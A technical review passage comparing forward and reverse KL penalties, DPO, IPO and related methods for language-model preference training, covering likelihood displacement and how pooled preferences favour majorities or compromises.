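The strongest results for forward KL come from RLVR. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured variety by whether a model solves a problem at least once in several attempts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries using problems from the BIRD benchmark, then tested it on BIRD and on a less familiar benchmark, Spider. Their baseline was GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

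| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, one attempt | Spider, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Forward and reverse KL did equally well on BIRD, but forward KL did better on problems unlike the training data. When the SQL-trained models were tested on mathematics, the average multi-attempt score was 61.0% with forward KL and 48.5% with reverse KL, compared with 60.4% before training. The differences were smaller when models were trained on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 70.4% with forward KL and 68.0% with reverse KL, up from 65.4%.

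Li and colleagues also built a model that answered SQL problems in five recognizable styles and sampled it 32 times per problem. After training with a reverse-KL penalty, most outputs were in one style. Training with a forward-KL penalty preserved much more of the mix of styles.

These comparisons change more than the direction of the divergence. Before training, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem from the starting model. If at least six were correct (seven for Qwen), they set the problem aside, stored a correct answer and applied the forward-KL term only to that answer. They applied no penalty to the harder problems. The penalty therefore targets the reference model's correct answers on problems it already solves, rather than everything it writes. In effect, the model practises old correct answers while it explores new problems, and an appendix compares the method to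 experience replay, an older technique of retraining on stored examples.

Some of their results help separate these influences. With α-divergences in the same scheme, the 16-attempt score on Spider rose steadily from 80.1% at α = 0.2 to 83.6% at α = 0.8, and it reached 85.7% with forward KL. This suggests that the divergence matters. But the weight on the penalty matters about as much. With Jensen-Shannon, raising it from 0.01 to 0.2 lifted the BIRD score from 68.1% to 72.4%. The same weight may also have a stronger effect with one divergence than another, so part of the α trend could come from differences in the strength of the penalty.

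Changing the data had a similar effect. When every problem was used for both exploration and practice, with Jensen-Shannon throughout, the 16-attempt score on BIRD reached 76.6%, above the untrained model's 75.0%, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO. Testing a reverse-KL penalty on the same stored answers would show more clearly how much the direction of the divergence adds.

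### DMPO: matching a distribution within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) proposes DMPO, which tries to approximate a forward-KL fit without sampling from the target. It takes the group of responses that GRPO has already sampled, usually eight, and gives each a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where α is now a temperature. It then computes the policy's shares within the group and adds their squared difference from the target shares to the GRPO loss. DMPO uses squared error instead of forward KL because squared error keeps training stable when one of the policy's shares is close to zero.

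Because the group comes from the policy itself, forward KL loses much of its protective effect. If the policy has stopped producing a kind of solution, the group contains no examples of it, so nothing pulls the policy back toward it. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which the group contains no valid solution.

DMPO also calculates the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, to avoid penalizing long responses. If two 400-token responses have averages that differ by 0.01, their shares within the group are almost equal, yet the policy is about 55 times as likely to write one as the other. So a perfect match within the group doesn't mean that the policy samples in the target proportions, although the paper presents such sampling as a property of the method.

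The target distribution is also much flatter than in ordinary training. Rewards run from 0 to about 1.1, and the best temperatures were around 1, so a response with the highest reward gets only about three times the share of the target distribution that a response with zero reward gets. This is similar to using a β near 1 in RLHF instead of 0.01.

DMPO scored higher than GRPO on hard optimization puzzles, such as finding a short route through many cities. The score compares each solution with one from a conventional algorithm, so a route 25% longer earns 80%. DMPO scored 43.9% on text puzzles, against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on puzzles with images, against 38.4%. On mathematics, its average accuracy was 44.5%, against 42.5% for GRPO.

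Better solutions may mean that the policy explored more during training, but they don't show that its final answers are more varied. DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's, which Li, Li and colleagues interpret as "structured diversity". The matching term without the GRPO loss scored 38.5% on the image puzzles, about the same as GRPO alone. Their comparison of squared error with Jensen-Shannon is hard to use because the squared-error score appears to come from the text puzzles and the Jensen-Shannon score from the image puzzles.

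### Measuring both divergences during training

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how a reverse-KL penalty affects the forward KL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until just before its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, began to fall. They then used that version as the reference model and continued training with penalty weights from 0.001 to 1.

After 100 more steps, runs with a larger β had a far smaller reverse KL. The forward KL also fell as β rose, but much more slowly. A policy produces this pattern when it stays within what the reference model would write but neglects part of it. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the policy gives one of them once in a million times, the reverse KL is 0.69 and the forward KL is 6.2. Accuracy eventually declined despite the penalty when β was 0.1 or below, while at a β of 1 it stayed stable but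 stopped improving.

Huang and colleagues removed the penalty instead of switching to forward KL. They added one correct answer from the reference model to each group of training samples and changed the update rule to treat the policy as a mixture with the reference model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37.1% to 43.0%, and the average 16-attempt score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 62.3%. Adding the reference answers was enough to prevent the decline, while the new update rule without them only delayed it.

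They blame the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL for the original decline, but the way programs estimate the penalty complicates this explanation. GRPO estimates the reverse KL from the policy's own samples with the formula

$$k_3=\rho-\log\rho-1,\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Its average is the reverse KL, because $\rho$ averages 1 over the policy's samples. Training, however, uses the gradient of the formula, with the samples held fixed. This gradient is $(1-\rho)\nabla\log\pi$. The first part averages to zero, and the rest averages to

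$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\rho\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

which is the gradient of the forward KL. A program can thus report one divergence and train on the other. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have done this by accident. An alternative formula, $k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$, gives the correct reverse-KL gradient.

GRPO applies the formula one token at a time, to text the policy itself has generated. The accidental forward KL therefore protects alternative next words, but not whole answers whose openings the policy no longer writes. Huang and colleagues used $k_3$ in their main experiments and repeated them with $k_2$. With both, accuracy declined under the weaker penalties and stagnated under the strongest. They conclude that the problem is the KL objective, not how it is estimated. But the results fit at least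 as well with another explanation, that both formulas rely on the policy's own samples and so cannot restore an answer that has disappeared from them.

### Crediting the divergence, the target or the data

The best evidence that the divergence matters by itself is Kruszewski and colleagues' experiment on Lean proofs, which held the target fixed. Settings near forward KL kept more problems solvable. The α-divergence runs on SQL also support this, but they controlled the penalty's strength less tightly. In f-DPO, changing the divergence also changes the optimum, and the added variety came with lower accuracy. DMPO's gains probably come more from its flat target and extra training signal than from forward KL, which it only loosely approximates. ARMOR's stability comes from reference answers in the training data, and stored correct answers probably account for much of the improvement in *The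 Choice of Divergence*.

These RLVR experiments all reward correctness, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people want different things. When preferences differ, the forward-KL optimum produces a minority's preferred response a few percent of the time instead of almost never, provided that the pooled reward scores that response close enough to the top one and the reference model produces it reasonably often.

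## What DPO fits, and where its training drifts

DPO starts from the same formula for the regularized optimum as RLHF. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods share an optimum whenever the best fit to the comparisons has finite rewards, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. But RLHF trains on the policy's own samples, while DPO trains on a fixed set of compared responses. This difference changes which divergence training reduces and, with ordinary datasets, can take the policy far from the shared optimum.

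### A forward-KL fit to a narrow target

RLHF reduces the reverse KL to the regularized optimum $\pi^*$. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, show that a generalized form of DPO reduces the forward KL instead. Suppose the reference model writes $K$ responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The generalized loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\log\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r(y_j)/\beta}},\qquad u_i=\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}$$

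The responses are sampled from the reference model, so as $K$ grows, weighting them by $w_i$ turns an average over the samples into an average over $\pi^*$. The sum of the $u_j$ approaches $K$ for any policy, because $u$ averages 1 over the reference model's responses. The remaining term is the average of $-\log\pi(y)$ over $\pi^*$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant.

Ordinary DPO is far from this limit. It compares two responses, its label gives one of them all the weight, and β multiplies the policy's log-ratio instead of dividing the reward. An exact version of the result still holds for a single pair. If a share $p$ of people prefer one response, the average DPO loss is a constant plus the forward KL from their judgments ($p$ and $1-p$) to the judgments the policy implies. So DPO makes the implied judgments match the split of opinion, but it magnifies the policy's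 own odds as RLHF does.

Ji and colleagues expect the direction of the divergence to matter because a model that writes one token at a time cannot represent every possible $\pi^*$. Such a model, fitted by forward KL, would cover all the target's modes and some of the poor text between them, as the single bell curve did. They found signs of this when they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. On one prompt, the DPO policy gave too much probability to responses that the reference model rarely writes. The policy trained with EXO, their own reverse-KL method, closely matched the optimum on the reference model's more common responses.

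They also trained Pythia 2.8B on human comparisons of summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the starting model's 57% of the time, and preferred EXO's to the starting model's 83% of the time. These win rates measure the quality of the summaries but not how many modes the model covers. The direction of the KL may explain only part of the difference, because EXO also softens each label slightly, which gives every pair a finite best gap.

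Wider coverage would do little for a minority in any case, because a forward-KL fit to a concentrated target is also concentrated. In the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, $\pi^*$ gives the minority's response about one time in a million, and so would a policy that fit it perfectly. Forward KL weights each response by its probability under the target, so making that response a million times rarer still would raise the divergence by only about 0.00001. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), which applies Ji and colleagues' interpretation to image generators, warns that forward KL harshly penalizes a low probability on "any output favored by the optimal policy", but at the usual values of β the optimal policy rarely favors a minority's response.

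### When one label looks like unanimity

These results assume that training has access to the true shares. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the errors that arise when no set of scores fits the preferences, when the model cannot express the best scores, and when there are too few data. The first kind can occur even when the preferences contain no cycle. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, a single score per response implies that 69% prefer A to C. If the real share is 60% or 90%, a larger model cannot remove the error.

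Having too little data has a more drastic effect. As *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out, preference datasets often contain only one or a few judgments of each pair. A single judgment is always unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer a response, three judgments will still all agree 52% of the time.

As with a reward model, no finite gap is the best fit to a unanimous preference. Let $h$ be the log of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. The push to increase it further is

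$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial h}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

This is positive for every finite $h$. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 when the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and to 0.007 when they have grown by $e^{50}$. At β = 1, the same losses require factors of only $e$ and $e^{5}$. A larger β therefore makes the push fade sooner, but the loss is still lowest when the rejected response has zero probability relative to the chosen one. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) notes that β also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it shrinks the updates. A short run with a small β may therefore change the model less than the formula for the optimum suggests.

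Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three possible responses and one label for each pair. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy always gave A, at every β they tried.

They argue that RLHF often avoids this outcome because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps it from fitting the labels perfectly. Its scores stay finite, so β can still limit the policy. This protection is partial and weakens as β shrinks. If the reward gap between two responses is 3, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by 20 at β = 1 but by about $10^{13}$ at β = 0.1. Stopping DPO early also keeps the gap finite.

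Whether a minority's preferred answer keeps any probability depends on who happened to judge the pair. Suppose 20% of people prefer one answer to another, and the pair is compared once. The minority's answer loses 80% of the time, and the exact DPO solution then gives it no probability relative to the winner. The other 20% of the time, the minority's answer wins and the majority's answer gets none. Even with five independent comparisons, the minority's answer loses all of them 33% of the time.

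If a model memorized such labels for many similar prompts, it would give the majority's answer on about 80% of them and the minority's on the rest. Its answers would look proportionally spread across prompts, but a user who repeated one prompt would always see the same answer. A model that treats the prompts alike pools their labels, as a reward model does, so the gap stays finite.

### IPO: a finite target for the gap

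Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the unbounded reward with a response's average win rate. As Shirali and colleagues note, this is the Borda score $B(y)$, now used directly as the objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[B(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*_{\text{IPO}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{B(y)/\beta}$$

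A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the optimum never changes the reference model's odds by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. For recorded pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2\Big]$$

Training widens the gap $h$ until it reaches $1/(2\beta)$ and narrows it if it goes past that. When labels conflict, their targets are averaged, so an 80/20 split gives a target of $0.8-0.2=0.6$ times $1/(2\beta)$.

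The table shows how often the ideal policy gives the majority's response when there are only two responses, 80% of people prefer one of them, and the reference model gives each half the time. The "one label" columns assume the single judge sided with the majority.

| β | DPO, split known | DPO, one label | IPO, split known | IPO, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 57% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 100% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
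| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 100% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The same β means different things in the two methods because their rewards have different scales. IPO restores β's control over the result, even when the data look unanimous. At β = 0.1, the minority's response appears about 5% of the time if the split is known and 0.7% if there is one label. At β = 0.01, it almost never appears.

With only one label per pair, IPO also treats near-ties and clear preferences the same way. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO gives every pair the same target, which is too large when people are almost evenly split and too small when one response is clearly better. If two answers are almost equally popular, IPO still favours whichever one the single judge chose.

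Like DPO, IPO can also have more than one optimal policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's optimum is unique if the compared responses cover everything the reference model can write, but no text dataset does. In their counterexample, the reference model gives three responses equally often and people compare only the first two. The loss fixes the ratio between those two but not their combined share. At β = 1, a policy that splits all its output 62 to 38 between them fits perfectly, and so does one that gives the third response 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% in the same ratio.

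### How the chosen response can lose probability

DPO's loss likewise depends only on a ratio, here between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model. Suppose both responses start at 10%. If training cuts the chosen one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.001%, the odds between them improve a thousandfold and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41 at β = 0.1, while the total probability of all other responses rises from 80% to 99%. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* observes that with one label per pair, some policies that minimize the loss put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the data.

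Such solutions exist, but training may not find them. If every response had a separately adjustable score, a DPO update on one pair would always raise the chosen response's probability. In a neural network, both responses depend on the same parameters, so the update can lower that probability instead. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss.

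Displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the preferred answer, occurred in an experiment with a single prompt and one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement, and DPO trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely. Displacement also occurred with IPO and in models without SFT.

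A simplified version of their mathematics shows how this can happen. The model scores each word by comparing its hidden state with a fixed list of numbers for that word. Suppose each list has just one number: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, $-1-(-2)=+1$, which is towards "Yes". If the model starts with "No" at 85%, "Yes" at 10% and "Never" at 5%, a move of 2 units makes "Yes" 86% likely and "No" 13%. This still satisfies the training preference, because the odds of "No" over "Never" rise sevenfold.

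Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a condition that applies to whole responses. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, and let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the weights that the loss gives to raising one and lowering the other. For very small steps on one pair,

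$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_w)=d_w\|s_w\|^2-d_l\,\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$$

The first term raises the log-probability of the chosen response. The second lowers it if the two responses' gradients point in similar directions, because a step that makes the rejected response less likely then makes the chosen one less likely too. DPO and IPO set $d_w=d_l$, so the chosen response's log-probability falls whenever $\rho\,\|s_l\|>\|s_w\|$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the gradients. For example, if $\rho=0.8$ and the rejected gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, the left side is 1.2 times the right. Both log-probabilities then fall, and the rejected response's falls about five times as fast.

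To avoid this, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ has to lie between $\rho\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$ and $\|s_l\|/(\rho\|s_w\|)$, a range that Chen and colleagues call the disentanglement band. In the example, the band runs from 1.2 to about 1.9, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. Above the band, both responses become more likely. Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients during training to keep the ratio near the middle of the band.

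Calibration usually produced the intended pattern in models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B, but its benefits varied. Adding calibration to DPO raised the average benchmark score from 24.3 to 36.4 on Mistral-7B, but only from 44.8 to 45.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. The uncalibrated Mistral model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, while most other methods scored about 60%, so calibration seems mainly to have fixed a failed training run. These scores don't measure whether the model kept several acceptable answers.

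*AdaDPO* (2026) distinguishes displacement from *gradient imbalance*. DPO gives the two log-probabilities equal weight, but the same change in probability shifts a log-probability more when the probability is small. If the chosen response has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 0.1%, the same small change in probability affects the loss 100 times as much for the rejected response. Training then mainly suppresses the rejected response, which can happen even while the chosen one's probability is still rising.

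### Where the lost probability goes

The probability that both responses lose often goes to whatever the model already favours. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) credits this explanation to Ren and Sutherland, who call it the squeezing effect. Once the two responses diverge, the later words of the rejected one follow text that the chosen one doesn't contain, so at those positions training directly lowers the rejected word's probability without directly raising a chosen word's. Lowering one word's score by gradient descent raises every other word's score in proportion to its current probability. If four words have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and the last is rejected, a single large step can change them to 75%, 21%, 4% and 0.05%. The third word loses more than half its probability even though it wasn't rejected.

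Trained models show similar patterns. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when Pythia-410M was trained on the HH-RLHF comparisons, both chosen and rejected responses lost probability, high-confidence outputs gained it, and already unlikely text lost a disproportionate amount. Displacement is not universal, though. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, DPO's implied reward for chosen responses rose early and then dropped to about +2, while the reward for rejected responses fell to −25. Because the reward for chosen responses stayed positive, they were still more likely than under the reference model.

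Displacement depends heavily on which pairs are in the data. Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similarly a model represents two responses internally, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The most similar pairs caused severe displacement, while the least similar ones made the chosen responses more likely. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where many other responses are just as good. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that mathematics is more vulnerable because few responses are correct.

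This drift can also make training do the opposite of what was intended. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favour of another. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the fall.

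These experiments didn't track groups of people with different opinions, so the consequences for minorities are an inference. Squeezing should hurt a minority's answer if the reference model seldom gives it, even when the answer never appears in a comparison. It could help the minority if the reference model already tends to give that answer. Disagreement may also make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues prove that a chosen response loses more probability when it appears as the rejected response in other examples, and an answer that 20% of people prefer will often be rejected.

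A common remedy is to add an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the chosen responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used such a term, and the implied reward of the chosen responses stayed within 0.08 of zero while the implied reward of the rejected ones fell to −14.2. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, an SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more. SFT favours spreading probability in proportion to the recorded choices, so the added term counteracts the concentration that the DPO term produces, to a degree that depends on its weight.

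## When a compromise wins and when the majority takes all

RLHF and DPO rank responses by their Borda scores in the pooled comparisons, so the top-ranked response may be the majority's favourite or a compromise. The larger its lead relative to β, the more often the model produces it, and a small β makes it nearly certain.

### Three groups of readers

The example of short, medium and long summaries can produce all three outcomes, depending on the readers. In the original version by Shirali and colleagues, there are three groups of equal size. One values long summaries at 4 and medium ones at 1, another values short summaries at 4 and medium ones at 1, and the third values medium summaries at 1. All other values are 0. Suppose judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, every pair of lengths is compared equally often, and the reference model writes each length equally often.

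Between medium and long summaries, readers who like short ones and readers who like medium ones both pick medium 73% of the time. Readers who like long summaries pick medium only 5% of the time. Overall, medium wins 50.3% of the votes, and by symmetry it does equally well against short. Its fitted reward is therefore higher than the others' by $\log(0.503/0.497)$, or about 0.013.

At β = 0.1 this lead has little effect, and 36% of the optimal policy's summaries are medium. The share rises to 64% at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.001 fewer than one summary in 100,000 is short or long. A policy trained on the average rewards would produce medium summaries least often, because medium has the lowest average. At β = 0.1 they would make up only about 2% of its output. The pooling therefore puts medium first, and optimization then enlarges its lead.

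Changing the sizes of the groups changes the winner:

| Readers who like long / short / medium best | Highest fitted reward | Lead over the next | Short / medium / long at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | Medium | 0.013 | 32% / 36% / 32% | 18% / 64% / 18% |
| 34% / 33% / 33% | Long | 0.003 | 29% / 35% / 36% | 6% / 40% / 54% |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | Long | 0.66 | 0.1% / 0.1% / 99.8% | almost all long |
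| 50% / 50% / 0% | Short and long, tied | none | 49.7% / 0.5% / 49.7% | 50% / almost none / 50% |

With equal groups, medium summaries lead so narrowly that they lose the lead when the readers who like long summaries grow from 33.3% to 34% of the population. At 60%, the result is majority capture. If nobody likes medium best and the other two groups are equal, the policy gives each group's favourite half the time, which is a proportional spread. But if 51% of readers liked long summaries best and 49% short ones, long summaries would outnumber short ones by nearly 90 to 1 at β = 0.01.

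How reliably people choose also matters. Suppose the three groups are again equal in size, but everyone always picks the summary they value more and tosses a coin when they value two equally. A strong preference for long summaries then has no more effect than a mild preference for medium ones. Two thirds of readers choose medium over long, and two thirds choose it over short, so medium's lead rises from 0.013 to 0.69 and it makes up 99.8% of the output at β = 0.1.

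### How a poor option can choose the winner

Medium summaries win in that example only because some readers like them best. A compromise can also win when it is nobody's first choice, but it loses to the majority's favourite in the following invented example. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, C, B and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, so that C is the compromise. If people always choose the response they rank higher, A wins 60% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 40%. The fitted model scores A about 0.27 higher than C, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy favours A over C by 15 to 1.

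If we add a poor response, D, which both groups rank just below C, the majority ranks the four responses A, C, D, B and the minority ranks them B, C, D, A. Preferences among A, B and C are unchanged, so 60% of people still prefer A to C. But everyone prefers C to D, while 40% of people prefer D to A. C now wins 67% of its comparisons and A still wins 60%. C's fitted reward is about 0.22 higher than A's, which at β = 0.1 gives odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of C.

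| Response | Share of output at β = 0.1, without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| A, the majority's favourite | 93.4% | 10.1% |
| C, the compromise | 6.2% | 89.8% |
| B, the minority's favourite | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| D, the poor option | not available | 0.002% |

These figures assume that the reference model gives each available response equally often. D appears about once in 50,000 answers, so a user would almost never see the response that decided the winner.

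D has this effect because the minority dislikes A even more than it dislikes D. If everyone ranked D last, the other three responses would gain equally and A would stay ahead. If A, B and C are equally common in the comparison data, D must also make up more than a seventh of the responses for C to overtake A.

Comparisons don't record how much people like C, so its win could leave them better or worse off. Suppose each person values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, which gives A an average of 0.6. Adding D makes people better off if everyone values C at 0.9, and worse off if everyone values it at 0.5.

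In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe the case without D in a different setting. Their "voters" are three prompts that a model cannot tell apart, and the candidates are three strategies for answering them. The strategy they call a "compromise candidate" has the highest total utility but loses with a Borda count of 3 to the winner's 4. A developer who knew which features made the compromise good could tell labellers to reward them, but Zhao and colleagues object that training should be able to find good strategies that nobody has already identified.

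Small changes in the comparison data can reverse a ranking. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equal groups disagree about two responses, and a third response is everyone's second choice. Raising the third response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also looked for such reversals in 1,519 Pew survey questions, using rewards inferred from the answers of different political groups. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the probability between alternatives was enough. For the other 80% of the questions, the ranking stayed the same whatever the mix of alternatives.

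### Six conditions

The two examples suggest which features of the data and the training favour each outcome:

| Condition | Helps a compromise | Helps the majority's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Middle response | The data include one that most people rank fairly high | People compare only the groups' favourites |
| Group sizes | No group dominates, and some people like the middle response best | One group is clearly larger than the rest combined |
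| Alternatives | Many are mediocre responses that each group still prefers to the other group's favourite | There are few such responses, or everyone ranks them last |
| Pooling of labels | Every vote counts, so broad acceptability adds up | Developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair |
| β | A small β, if the compromise already leads | A small β, if the majority's favourite already leads |
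| Reference model | It often writes the middle response | It often writes the majority's favourite |

The simplest way for the majority to take all is for the comparisons to leave out a compromise response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and seriously harms students who need the money. An answer with one line about the grant might satisfy nearly everyone, but if people only compare answers about the grant with answers about something else, the data contain no direct evidence that they would like that compromise.

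Majority-vote labels usually remove the advantage that poor alternatives give a compromise. In the invented example, A beats every other response by 60 to 40, so it wins under these labels with or without D. But a compromise can also win majority votes, as medium does when the three groups of readers are equal in size and a slim majority of choices favours it over each of the other lengths. With majority labels from a very large panel, medium would win every recorded comparison with another length, and a larger lead for medium would always fit the labels better.

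The reference model can make a compromise rare in the output even when it has the highest reward, or common when it doesn't. Suppose the reference model writes medium summaries 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between short and long. With three equal groups of readers and β = 0.01, medium summaries make up 3.5% of the output instead of 64%. At β = 0.001 they make up more than 99.9%, because the reward gap then outweighs the reference model's low probability of writing them.

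### Experiments with simulated groups

A small simulation by Shirali and colleagues comes closest to testing a compromise. They placed 40 possible responses on a circle and created three equal groups of users. For each prompt, one group's ideal response was at a central position, and the other two groups' ideals were ten steps away, one on each side. The average reward was highest near the two outer positions, but DPO favoured the centre, as the Borda scores predict. The centre was also one group's favourite, so the simulation doesn't show whether a response that is no group's first choice would win.

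Shirali and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on about 160,000 pairs of chatbot responses, with new labels from three simulated types of user. One type preferred long responses, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on the mixed labels put the responses in the same order as the true average reward for 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO did so for 67.4%. Using only labels on which all three types agreed raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. So pooling caused some errors, but they didn't report how often the trained model wrote medium-length responses.

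In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated majority that wanted positive reviews supplied 80% of the preference data, and a simulated minority that wanted short reviews supplied the other 20%. After RLHF with a single reward model, the reviews were very positive but longer than the minority wanted.

A review can be both short and positive, so the two groups' preferences are compatible. Max-min training, which focuses on whichever group is worst served, produced such reviews, so GPT-2 was able to write them. Ideal pooling should have favoured them too. If two reviews are equally positive, the majority should split evenly and the minority should choose the shorter one, giving it 60% of the votes. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would then prefer the shorter review by 58 to 1, other things being equal. The Borda rule alone therefore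 can't explain the result. The reward model may have failed to learn the weaker signal, or the classifier that supplied the majority's labels may have scored longer reviews as more positive.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a larger test on Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to play the users. In one pair of groups, the majority wanted answers that a primary-school child could understand, and the minority wanted answers that only a specialist could follow. The researchers varied the ratio between them. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with each group's choices, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preference, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's:

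| Majority to minority | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The reward model's accuracy for the minority fell by more than 20 points between 1:1 and 2:1, but by only seven more between 2:1 and 10:1. This fits the theory, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. A two-to-one majority already reverses the order on many contested pairs, and a larger majority mainly widens the gap between the two scores.

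The win rates come from only 50 prompts, so each is uncertain by about 7 points. But the two other pairs of groups, one about brevity and the other about friendliness, gave similar results. At 10:1, all three majorities preferred the trained model more than half the time, while the three minorities preferred it only 45% or 46% of the time. Training clearly followed the majority, but the minorities lost only a little compared with the original model. These figures don't show that the minorities' preferred styles had vanished, and the experiment didn't count how often each style appeared.

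Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much worse a policy trained on a single reward serves a group than one trained for that group alone. The bound is higher for groups that are smaller or have more distinctive preferences. They call this an impossibility result, but it concerns serving every group as well as its own policy would, so it doesn't rule out a compromise that all the groups find acceptable.

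### Training toward one side of a value question

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied how completely one side takes over, and whether a model can still express the other side when a user asks for it. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values. The questions cover six such contrasts, including individualism against collectivism. For each contrast, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side and tested it on questions left out of training. Some of these came from work and family, two topics that were excluded from training entirely.

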